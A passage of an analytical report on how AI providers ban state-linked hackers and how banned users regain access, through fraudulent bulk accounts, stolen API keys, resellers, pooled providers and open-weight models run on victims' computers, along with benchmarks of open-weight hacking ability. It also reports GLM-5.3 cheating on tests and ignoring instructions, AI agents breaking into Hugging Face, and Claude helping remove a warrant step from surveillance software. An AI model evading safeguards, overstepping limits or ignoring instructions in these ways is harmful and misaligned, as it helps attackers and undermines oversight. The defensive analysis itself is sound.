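| Five groups, OpenAI, February 2024 | Not published; one group had used the models throughout 2023 | No significant attacks found | Accounts resembling Emerald Sleet's were on ChatGPT within a year |
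| Contagious Interview, Anthropic, October 2024 | Immediate for two of four accounts | None known through Claude | The campaign continued without those accounts |
| Attacks on Vietnam, Anthropic, August 2025 | Not published; use lasted nine months | Telecoms companies and government databases apparently breached | Not published, nor is it clear whether Anthropic closed the accounts |
| GTG-1002, Anthropic, September 2025 | About two weeks | A handful of some 30 targets breached | Not published |
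| Chinese-language phishing, OpenAI, October 2025 | Not published | Phishing emails sent; number of victims not published | Not published |
| APT42, Google, November 2025 | Not published | Not published | Named again in February 2026, possibly for the same activity |
| GTG-20006, Anthropic, 2026 | Not published; use may have lasted three to seven months | Email from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records | Hotel attacks continued on 31 July, but the date of any ban is not published |
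| GTG-10007, Anthropic, 2026 | Not published; use lasted at least a month | An education company and a retailer breached; citizens' records taken | Not published |

Only two of the eight cases have a usable detection time. One was detected immediately and the other after about two weeks. The hackers in Vietnam used Claude for nine months, but some of that use may have come after Anthropic noticed them. Averaging these figures would be meaningless, especially since companies may be more willing to publish cases they caught quickly.

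The entries in the column on later activity depend on who was watching each group. Outside researchers were already following Contagious Interview, so they could see that it continued. OpenAI could recognise accounts like Emerald Sleet's because they were on its own service. If GTG-10007 had switched to another company's model the day after the ban, Anthropic would have seen only that the group was gone from its service, and could not have told whether its members had moved elsewhere or given up hacking.

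None of the cases shows how many days the hackers needed to get a new account. Without that figure, no one can calculate the share of time they had access, however carefully a provider records its detection times.

The harm done before a ban is also different from the harm the ban prevented. GTG-20006 stole a great deal while it had access to Claude, but it might have stolen much of it anyway, because Midnight Blizzard was a capable group long before it used AI. To estimate what a ban prevented, one would want to know which break-ins were under way when the provider closed the accounts, and how many later succeeded. A provider can often identify the break-ins from its own records, but it needs information from the victims or a company like Mandiant to learn how many succeeded.

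Providers have a reason to be vague about dates. A hacker who reads that a method went unnoticed for three months learns how long he can expect to use it. He may also work out which action gave him away. But a provider could publish the typical time to detection across all the state-linked accounts it closed in a year, along with the number of groups it later found again. An individual hacker would learn very little about his own chances from these figures, and outsiders could see whether bans were coming sooner and lasting longer.

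## How banned users regain access

No provider has published how long hackers take to return after a ban, but investigators have seen several ways to access a model without the provider's permission. Much of this evidence concerns criminals and companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. It often shows what an organised group can do, but not that intelligence services do it.

| Route | State-affiliated hackers | Others |
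|---|---|---|
| New accounts under false identities | Yes; one Chinese group also tried to automate registration | Criminals; Chinese AI companies, with thousands of accounts |
| Stolen API keys | No clear published case | Criminals; a hacktivist |
| Unauthorised resellers | No clear published case | Criminals; Chinese AI companies |
| Several providers used side by side | Yes, at least two Chinese groups | Fraudsters |
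| Open-weight models on a victim's computers | Suspected, one Chinese group | Criminals |

### Accounts in bulk

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6201, a group it links to China, had tried to use a free program that registers premium AI accounts automatically. The program supposedly gets past the tests that distinguish people from software, confirms the account by text message and then cancels the subscription. Google says such methods protect hackers' work from account bans, but it doesn't say whether UNC6201 obtained any accounts this way.

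Other state users had already opened accounts despite Anthropic's country restrictions. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in Iran, yet it found 16 Claude accounts belonging to two linked units that it ties to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. The units used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that secretly collected the identities of people on social networks.

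The largest numbers involve Chinese AI companies. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models, and at the peak sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 860 per account. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* presents the figures as Anthropic's allegation, and Anthropic competes with Alibaba. If the figures are roughly right, an organised group can obtain far more accounts than any hacking team is likely to need.

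Anthropic says Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, Alibaba "quickly" moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic doesn't say how quickly, but the second pool was ready before the ban, so the switch could have been almost immediate. A hacking team could do the same on a small scale by keeping three or four accounts in reserve.

Having many accounts also makes each one less conspicuous. Anthropic says another Chinese company, Moonshot, relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If Moonshot spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is fewer than many ordinary customers send.

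But accounts bought in bulk often share a supplier. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were using the same suppliers. A provider that recognises a supplier's network can close the accounts of all the supplier's customers at once, including customers it has never investigated. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one.

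### Somebody else's key

If a banned hacker opens a new account, even under a false name, closing it hurts nobody else. If the hacker uses a stolen API key instead, the requests appear to come from the customer who owns the key, and disabling it hurts that customer too. When that customer is a software company whose product sends thousands of requests a day, the hacker's requests are mixed in with the product's.

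A stolen API key makes a ban less effective. An investigator who notices the attack and looks up the account finds the victim's name and payment details. Closing the account would cut off the victim, and perhaps everyone who uses the victim's product. The provider can cancel the key instead, but the hacker loses nothing he paid for, and the provider may have learned nothing that would help it recognise him when he uses another key.

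In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys, so during that time he had no Claude account of his own for Anthropic to close. Anthropic says he attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. He had built a tool that found keys their owners had accidentally exposed, and he switched between them so that his requests blended in with the owners'.

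The criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took the key during a break-in, then used it to compromise a French retail chain and attack other organisations. Another criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, also switched to his victim's keys as soon as he had them. People who routinely break into companies can pick up replacement keys as they do so. State-affiliated hackers presumably come across keys too. None appear in the published cases, but that may only be because nobody has identified them when they were using a customer's key.

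Stolen credentials for AI services seem plentiful. Google found a server whose operator was managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. They included API keys for AI services and keys for other cloud services, and the published figure doesn't separate the two. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group, UNC6780, that collects logins for AI tools from its victims and sells them to other criminals.

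Malware that depends on a hosted model can also regain access with a new key. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the operators of PROMPTSPY, the Android backdoor that uses Gemini, can send it a new Gemini key after installing it on a victim's phone. Disabling the old key therefore interrupts the malware only until they supply another.

The main protection against stolen keys is the bill, because a company is likely to notice large charges and cancel the key. In several break-ins that Google's Mandiant investigators handled in 2026, thieves ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and in some cases up to $1 million before they lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours.

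Those thieves were reselling access, so they had a reason to use each key as heavily as possible. A spy who sends a few hundred requests a day adds much less to a large company's bill. The three-week and one-month cases suggest that moderate use can go on for weeks, although Anthropic doesn't say how heavily the hackers used the keys or who noticed. An agentic campaign on the scale of GTG-1002's would be harder to hide this way than occasional help with a script.

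### Buying access from a reseller

Instead of stealing keys, a hacker can buy access from resellers, who collect stolen keys and fraudulent accounts and pass their customers' requests through them. Help Net Security describes a reseller that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of models the reseller claims are the most advanced. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think the reseller could only make a profit at that price by using stolen keys. The $100 assumed earlier for replacing a banned account would buy more than six weeks of this service.

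龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese account of an interview that Google's John Hultquist gave the Financial Times, reports discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers also promise free new credentials if the provider closes the first account, so a banned customer would pay nothing extra and would only have to wait for the seller to respond.

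Criminals have also started to sell hacking tools that come with stolen access to AI models. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums.

Resellers are poor suppliers for an intelligence service, though. The $60 service has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Other resellers cheat their customers. Anthropic found that a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offering cheap access to Claude was sending customers' requests to a different model and stealing their logins. Even an honest reseller can read everything that passes through its servers. Some resellers sell their customers' conversations to AI companies as training material, and a spy's conversations might include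 the names of targets.

This may be why no published case clearly shows a state-affiliated hacker buying from a criminal reseller. But Anthropic says propagandists, some of them working for governments, used third-party services to mask their network addresses. It also says that many of the cases in its September report, though it doesn't say which, involved Chinese resellers.

### Several providers at once

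A hacker who uses several models can keep using the others after being banned from one. UNC5673, a Chinese group that has mainly attacked governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a single pool, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google says UNC5673's activity overlaps with that of Temp.HEX, the group that compiled information on people in Pakistan. Help Net Security reports that the Chinese espionage group using several models to write code for an attack pipeline had a program that could send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex.

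If Anthropic bans a group that also uses Google's models, its members can send their next request to Google. They lose whatever Claude did better, but they can keep working while they look for a new account. They may have replaced the first account by the time a second provider notices them. Bans interrupt the group's work only if several providers act at about the same time.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Claude to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance, thinking he was using Moonshot's model. A banned hacker who moved to one of these companies could have ended up using Claude again without knowing it, and Anthropic could have seen what he was doing. Closing the forwarding accounts ends this access, but it also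 stops Anthropic from seeing what these users do.

### A model on the victim's computers

Hackers who run an open-weight model themselves don't need an account with an AI provider, but they do need powerful hardware. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group it links to China, installed open-weight models in cloud systems the group had already broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The victims would then have paid for the computing, and no AI provider would have seen the requests.

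UNC6508 spies on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America and had kept access to some research networks for more than a year, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. A group that can stay hidden that long has time to set up and use a model. Nobody has reported that UNC6508 did this because of a ban. It may have wanted free computing, or to keep its work private.

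Only the victim or its cloud provider can shut down such a model, and either might notice the extra load on its processors. Hultquist warned in the interview that a company that has just installed its own AI systems expects its computing use to jump, so it could easily overlook an intruder's model. The better the available open-weight models are, the less the group gives up by using one instead of Claude or Gemini.

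### Software that outlives the ban

Some users don't need to regain access because they have already finished what they were using the model for. Anthropic describes a customer, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, covers all three national mobile networks and roughly 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise people by their voices after they change SIM cards.

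The system also uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant from this component. The dossier model runs on the service's own computers, so the system doesn't need Claude to write the dossiers. Anthropic closed the consultant's account and stopped his work on the software, but says it could not stop the system's deployment.

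Like Lakana 360, a phishing platform that a hacker had built with a model would keep working after a ban. Lakana 360 differs in that it is for watching a country's own population, and the people running it aren't hackers in the sense used here.

A ban can achieve more when it comes early in a project. In June 2026 Anthropic closed an account whose user was building a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The work was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of the surveillance against real people. The company behind the platform could finish it with another model, but it didn't yet have a working product to install.

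### If access is so easy, why does anyone steal it?

Evidence from Google suggests that access may be harder to get than this implies. Its researchers call the cost of premium models and powerful computers "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI, Help Net Security reports. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that demand for stolen logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools has risen sharply, and that average prices on underground markets more than doubled in 2026. Those prices would be hard to explain if anyone could get a good model for free.

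The price of a subscription is unlikely to stop an intelligence service, for which even $200 a month is trivial. Heavy use through an API costs much more. The thief who made 500,000 calls left his victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. At that rate, a campaign that sent 5,000 requests a day would cost $10,000 a day, though this is only a rough guide because requests vary a lot in length and price. A contractor paid for each inbox it hacks, as i-Soon allegedly was, would have to weigh that cost.

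Google's remark is therefore most convincing for criminals and small contractors. A large service can pay, but has difficulty doing so without revealing itself. It is also unclear how much bans contribute to the rising prices. Bans and cancelled keys reduce the supply of stolen access, which would push prices up, but so would a growing number of buyers.

### Checking who the user is

When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. This makes bulk accounts more expensive, because each one needs a document or a person willing to pose as its owner. It also slows the hacker's return if the check comes before the account can do much.

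Criminals already know how to get past identity checks on other services. GTG-50020 used bots to open accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and complete the required checks. He also lured people to imitation websites where they went through a real check, then took over their verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't report that he used either method to get into Claude. An intelligence service has a further advantage because its own government issues passports. Identity checks also don't prevent someone from using a stolen key whose owner has already passed the check.

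The checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no suitable document, and others, such as a journalist in Mali writing about the intelligence service, have good reasons not to send one to a foreign company.

### Limits by country and ownership

Blocking a country doesn't keep its hackers out. The Changsha group and the Iranian units used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. But the block forces them to disguise their location, which takes some effort and gives investigators something to look for. For example, a connection that belongs to a known reseller is suspicious even if the requests look harmless.

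The blocks mostly harm ordinary users in those countries. A student in Tehran loses access because of where she lives, while a security agency in the same city can assign staff to get around the block. If she uses a reseller anyway, she risks having her login stolen, and her account looks more like a hacker's.

A provider can also refuse companies owned by a firm in a blocked country, wherever they are registered. This would stop a Chinese contractor from opening an office in Singapore and buying access there, but only if the provider can identify the owner. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company MiniMax set up a service selling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. If a business can hide its ownership this way, an intelligence service probably can too. Strict checks would also delay honest foreign firms with complicated ownership.

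### Keeping the best models for vetted users

A provider can restrict its most dangerous models to people and organisations it has vetted, instead of checking everybody. A banned hacker might still get an ordinary account, but it would be less useful. There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and that all of them failed.

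He also tricked the automated testing system of a company that works with AI models into revealing the company's keys, then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Vetting a model's users isn't enough if one of them can't protect its keys. Each partner a provider admits is another place to steal access from, but a short list excludes independent researchers and small companies that need the same model to defend themselves.

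Strong safeguards on a public model can have a similar effect. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, gave up on that model because the safeguards got in the way, and continued the project with an older Claude model and a rival American company's best one. Its employees chose these because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Zhipu is an AI company collecting training data, not a hacking group, but this is a rare direct observation of someone abandoning a model because it had become too much trouble.

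### Telling the other providers

Zhipu's move is also a reason for providers to share information. If one provider closes an account and tells nobody, the user can simply switch to another. OpenAI once told Anthropic about banned users who had returned to OpenAI's service. Anthropic investigated and found a related political propaganda campaign in Kenya that was using Claude, apparently without government involvement. It closed the account and wrote new rules to detect the campaign's behavior patterns. Without the tip, the operators might have kept using Claude even if OpenAI kept banning them.

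Sharing information between companies is probably the most useful of these measures against a group like UNC5673, which pools accounts from three companies, because the group can lose access to all three at once. Sharing doesn't require every honest user to show a passport, and it can include technical traces that still identify a hacker after he changes his name. But it can't stop hackers from using an open-weight model, and the details of a stolen key mostly identify its rightful owner.

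Sharing can also spread mistakes. If companies automatically ban everyone on each other's lists, one company's mistaken suspicion could lock a person out of all the leading models at once, and that person might have to appeal to a company that never saw the original evidence. Sharing the evidence, as Microsoft promised to do in 2024, lets each provider check it first, but this takes longer, and the hacker can keep working in the meantime.

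### The wrong person's account

Google made a mistake of this kind in November 2026, in a case unrelated to hacking or the misuse of AI. Its automatic security system locked a user's account because the activity looked like a hijacking. ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026) reports that the account had been inactive for some time, and that activating a gift linked to a trial had apparently triggered the fraud detection. The user had the account back by the time Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded publicly, though most people who lose an account can't expect attention at that level.

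Flagging innocent users is hard to avoid because state-affiliated hackers are so rare. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to such hackers, and its detection system flags 90% of the hackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 hackers and about 100,000 innocent users, or about 111 innocent users for every hacker.

The figures are invented, but they show why a provider would rather ask a suspicious user for identification than ban them immediately. If 95% of the innocent users can pass the check, about 5,000 still lose their accounts. If half the hackers pass with false documents, the check removes 450 of them. The provider then shuts out about 11 innocent people for every hacker, and some of those hackers will return with a stolen key. Human investigators can be much more accurate by looking for links to known attacks, but they can't examine 100,000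 accounts in that much detail.

Making mistakes easier to correct can also make bans easier to undo. After the November incident, Google said it would let more users restore their accounts by confirming a text message, so that they could solve the problem "in seconds, without waiting on us". This works well for users whom an automatic system has locked out by accident. But the program that UNC6201 tried to use supposedly automates text-message confirmation, among other steps. A provider could offer quick recovery to users if it suspects only that someone else took over their accounts, and have a person conduct a slower review of users it suspects of hacking. That review would still have to be quick enough for security researchers whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

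## How much an actor loses by changing models

A banned hacker may lose very little if he can still get an account with another leading provider. He loses most if all the leading providers keep him out, because he then has to rely on open-weight models. Government institutes and private researchers have measured how far those models trail the best hosted ones at hacking.

### Seventy short tasks and a simulated company

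In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave 70 short hacking tasks to two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little hacking experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years of hacking experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt.

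GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The gap had been six to ten months when AISI tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In its own tests, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

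AISI also runs longer tests on simulated networks. In one, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the four to seven months in AISI's summary.

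AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to a skilled hacker, who could do a difficult step himself or use software that keeps track of the plan, as GTG-1002 did.

These lags compare open-weight models with older hosted ones, and the newest hosted models were much further ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability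 advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. GLM-5.2 came out after both but reached only step 11 on average.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the average for the best American models at 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The best American models were able to run code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

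### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement about the gap

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August, did much better. In Anthropic's tests on the same kind of Chrome flaws, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants governments to test such models, but CAISI reached a similar conclusion, putting GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on a combination of hacking tests.

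GLM-5.3 compares less well with closed models in other tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Even by Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-building tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

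In *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates the lag at six to seven months on its index of hacking tests. For AI ability in general, it found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The four-month lag is close to AISI's result on short hacking tasks, so the gap in hacking doesn't seem to be peculiar to AISI's tests. But CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, so the estimate evidently depends heavily on the choice of tests.

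| Tester | Model | What the tests covered | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking tests | About 4 months |
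| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro | General ability | About 8 months |

### From months to lost work

A hacker whose model is months behind loses more capability when models are improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need.

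If the doubling time is 4.7 months, a model that is L months behind can do tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4.7), which is about 1.8 for a four-month lag and 2.8 for a seven-month lag. If the best hosted model can do tasks that take an expert an hour, the open-weight model can do tasks of about 33 minutes with a four-month lag, or 21 minutes with a seven-month lag. The table shows how much these results depend on the doubling time.

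| Doubling time | Shorter by, if 4 months behind | Shorter by, if 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.0 months | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate of February 2026) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.1 months | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 months (illustrative) | 2.5 times | 5.0 times |

AISI's doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months, depending on which one model it leaves out. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. However, it gets a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

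The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that an open-weight model has the same abilities as the older hosted model it matches. It also mixes two kinds of test, since the doubling time comes from short tasks and the seven-month lag from a simulated network. With only the short tasks, where the lags were four and five months, the range narrows to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also did much better than the trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. If models now improve faster, a lag of the same length puts an actor further behind in capability, as the last row of the table shows.

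A hacker with a weaker model can still do a long job by splitting it into smaller pieces, but he has to supervise more of them. Suppose a job would take an expert 12 hours and the hacker spends five minutes checking each piece. With a model that handles one-hour pieces, he has 12 to check, which takes an hour. With 33-minute pieces he has about 22, which takes nearly two hours, and with 21-minute pieces he has about 34, which takes nearly three. An intelligence service can assign an officer to do up to two more hours of checking, but a freelancer doing many such jobs at once would get through fewer of them.

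### Where the tests may understate the loss

Reliability matters more in a real attack than in a test. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the first failed attempt might alert the victim. A model that completes an attack once in ten attempts needs seven attempts for a better than even chance of success, while one that succeeds six times in ten needs only one. Repeated failure matters much less when hackers look for flaws in a copy of the software in their own lab, as the Changsha group did.

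Open-weight models may be getting more reliable. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was much better than earlier open-weight models at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from mistakes, but still solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set of tests.

Another weakness of GLM-5.3, which a success rate can hide, is its reliance on memorised code. When Irregular asked it to find flaws that testers had deliberately put into open-source code, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Hosted models do this too, but a hacker attacking a company's private software can't count on the model having seen the original. GLM-5.3 also kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular told it not to, so an operator might worry that it would also ignore an instruction to avoid a heavily monitored server.

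The tests also don't measure the work of switching models. A group that has spent months writing instructions for Claude Code, as the operators of GTG-20006 did, would have to adapt them to the new model and learn which of its mistakes to look for. Most of this work only has to be done once, and a group that already uses several models has done much of it before any ban.

### Where they may overstate it

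A hacker with modest needs may lose nothing by changing models. Salmon Typhoon's translations and Forest Blizzard's basic scripts didn't require the best model of 2024, let alone the best of 2026. Even for more technical work, the newest hosted model isn't always better. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI tools find a common website flaw that lets users open other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, while Claude Code scored 32–37%, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

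An open-weight model may now be good enough for more demanding hackers too. GTG-1002 ran its campaign in September 2025, two months before Opus 4.5 came out. If AISI's tests are a fair guide, GLM-5.2 is probably at least as capable as the Claude models that GTG-1002 could use. A group planning the same campaign with GLM-5.2 today would be months behind the best models but no worse off than GTG-1002 was. It also wouldn't need to write all the surrounding software because, as Anthropic points out, free attack frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of it. This weakens Logan Graham's argument to Congress that Chinese hackers had to use American models because they lacked good alternatives.

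AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them. A well-funded service could train its own copy of a model on past operations. The model's safeguards would do little to stop it. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers asked again. After Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, it complied with every malicious request in one set of tests.

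Open-weight models are cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, a hacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though on a live network he might be caught after far fewer attempts.

The comparison with the best American models also exaggerates what a banned hacker loses. UK AISI and CAISI switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but ordinary accounts come with the safeguards on. CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.3 also includes models available only to vetted users, which a banned hacker usually couldn't use either. If the public version of a hosted model won't write an exploit but an altered copy of GLM-5.3 will, he may be better off with the altered copy for that task.

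### How much a model helps someone who can already hack

Most of these tests measure what a model can do alone, but state-affiliated hackers are often skilled and work alongside it. A better test of their loss would randomly assign skilled hackers to the best hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI, and give them all the same targets. Suppose the job took 10 hours with the hosted model, 14 with the open-weight one and 40 without AI. The hosted model would save the hackers 30 hours compared with using no AI, but a ban that made them switch to the open-weight model would add only four hours to the job.

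Anthropic's experiments with GLM-5.3 come closer to this than AISI's tests because they involved human researchers. One researcher gave a smaller version of the model public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Kumari reports that another researcher supervised GLM-5.3 for less than an hour over a day while it found unknown browser flaws and built an exploit from them.

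Experts ran these demonstrations without a comparison group. The results are good evidence that a skilled person can do serious work with an open-weight model, but they don't establish how much longer the work would have taken by hand or how much time Mythos Preview would have saved.

### Keeping the best hacking models back

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it publicly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that one of its main reasons was the model's ability to turn software flaws into the components of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. They work for Anthropic, but Epoch AI also found a major advance in building exploits when it combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests.

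In December 2025 OpenAI was preparing a programme for vetted users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August 2026 both companies required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. In September OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities.

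Restricting access to a model is a more direct form of denial than a ban, because it also works on hackers whom nobody has identified. The hackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and, as far as the company could tell, not Fable or Mythos, as one would expect if the restrictions work. But they still used the models they had to break into government agencies and companies. Withholding Mythos may have limited what they could do, but there is no sign that it discouraged them from hacking.

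The denial also lasts only until an open-weight model catches up. On Anthropic's test of Chrome exploits, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview about four months after AISI tested that model. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Within days of the launch, several developers had released modified versions, and nobody can recall those copies. The White House's voluntary reviews of models for hacking risk reportedly don't cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

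Restrictions may also slow other developers' efforts to catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because its developer, Moonshot, had trained it on Claude's answers, which lacked advanced hacking because of Anthropic's safeguards. American officials have accused Moonshot of such copying, but the link to Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is The Decoder's inference, and Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking. Zhipu's decision to give up copying Fable's hacking abilities fits the theory better, although Zhipu then turned to models with weaker safeguards.

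Withholding the best models also means that hackers lose less when they are banned. If only vetted defenders can use Mythos, a banned hacker loses only a weaker public model, which an open-weight one may nearly match. A provider may still be right to withhold its strongest model, since a hacker who never gets it can't do any damage with it before being banned.

Some defenders who don't get approval can use open-weight models instead, as the software-sharing company Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. But a small hospital is less likely to have staff who can set one up.

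The best argument for withholding a model is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before hackers have an equally good model to find them with. Users of Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Once customers have installed a fix, it protects them whichever model the hacker has. Until then, the fix can reveal the flaw to hackers, as it did to the users of exploit_agent. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

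## The legal record

As open-weight models improve, losing an account hinders a hacker less, so any serious punishment has to come from governments. Governments have charged and sanctioned many state-affiliated hackers, but there is little sign so far that they have done so because a hacker used commercial AI models.

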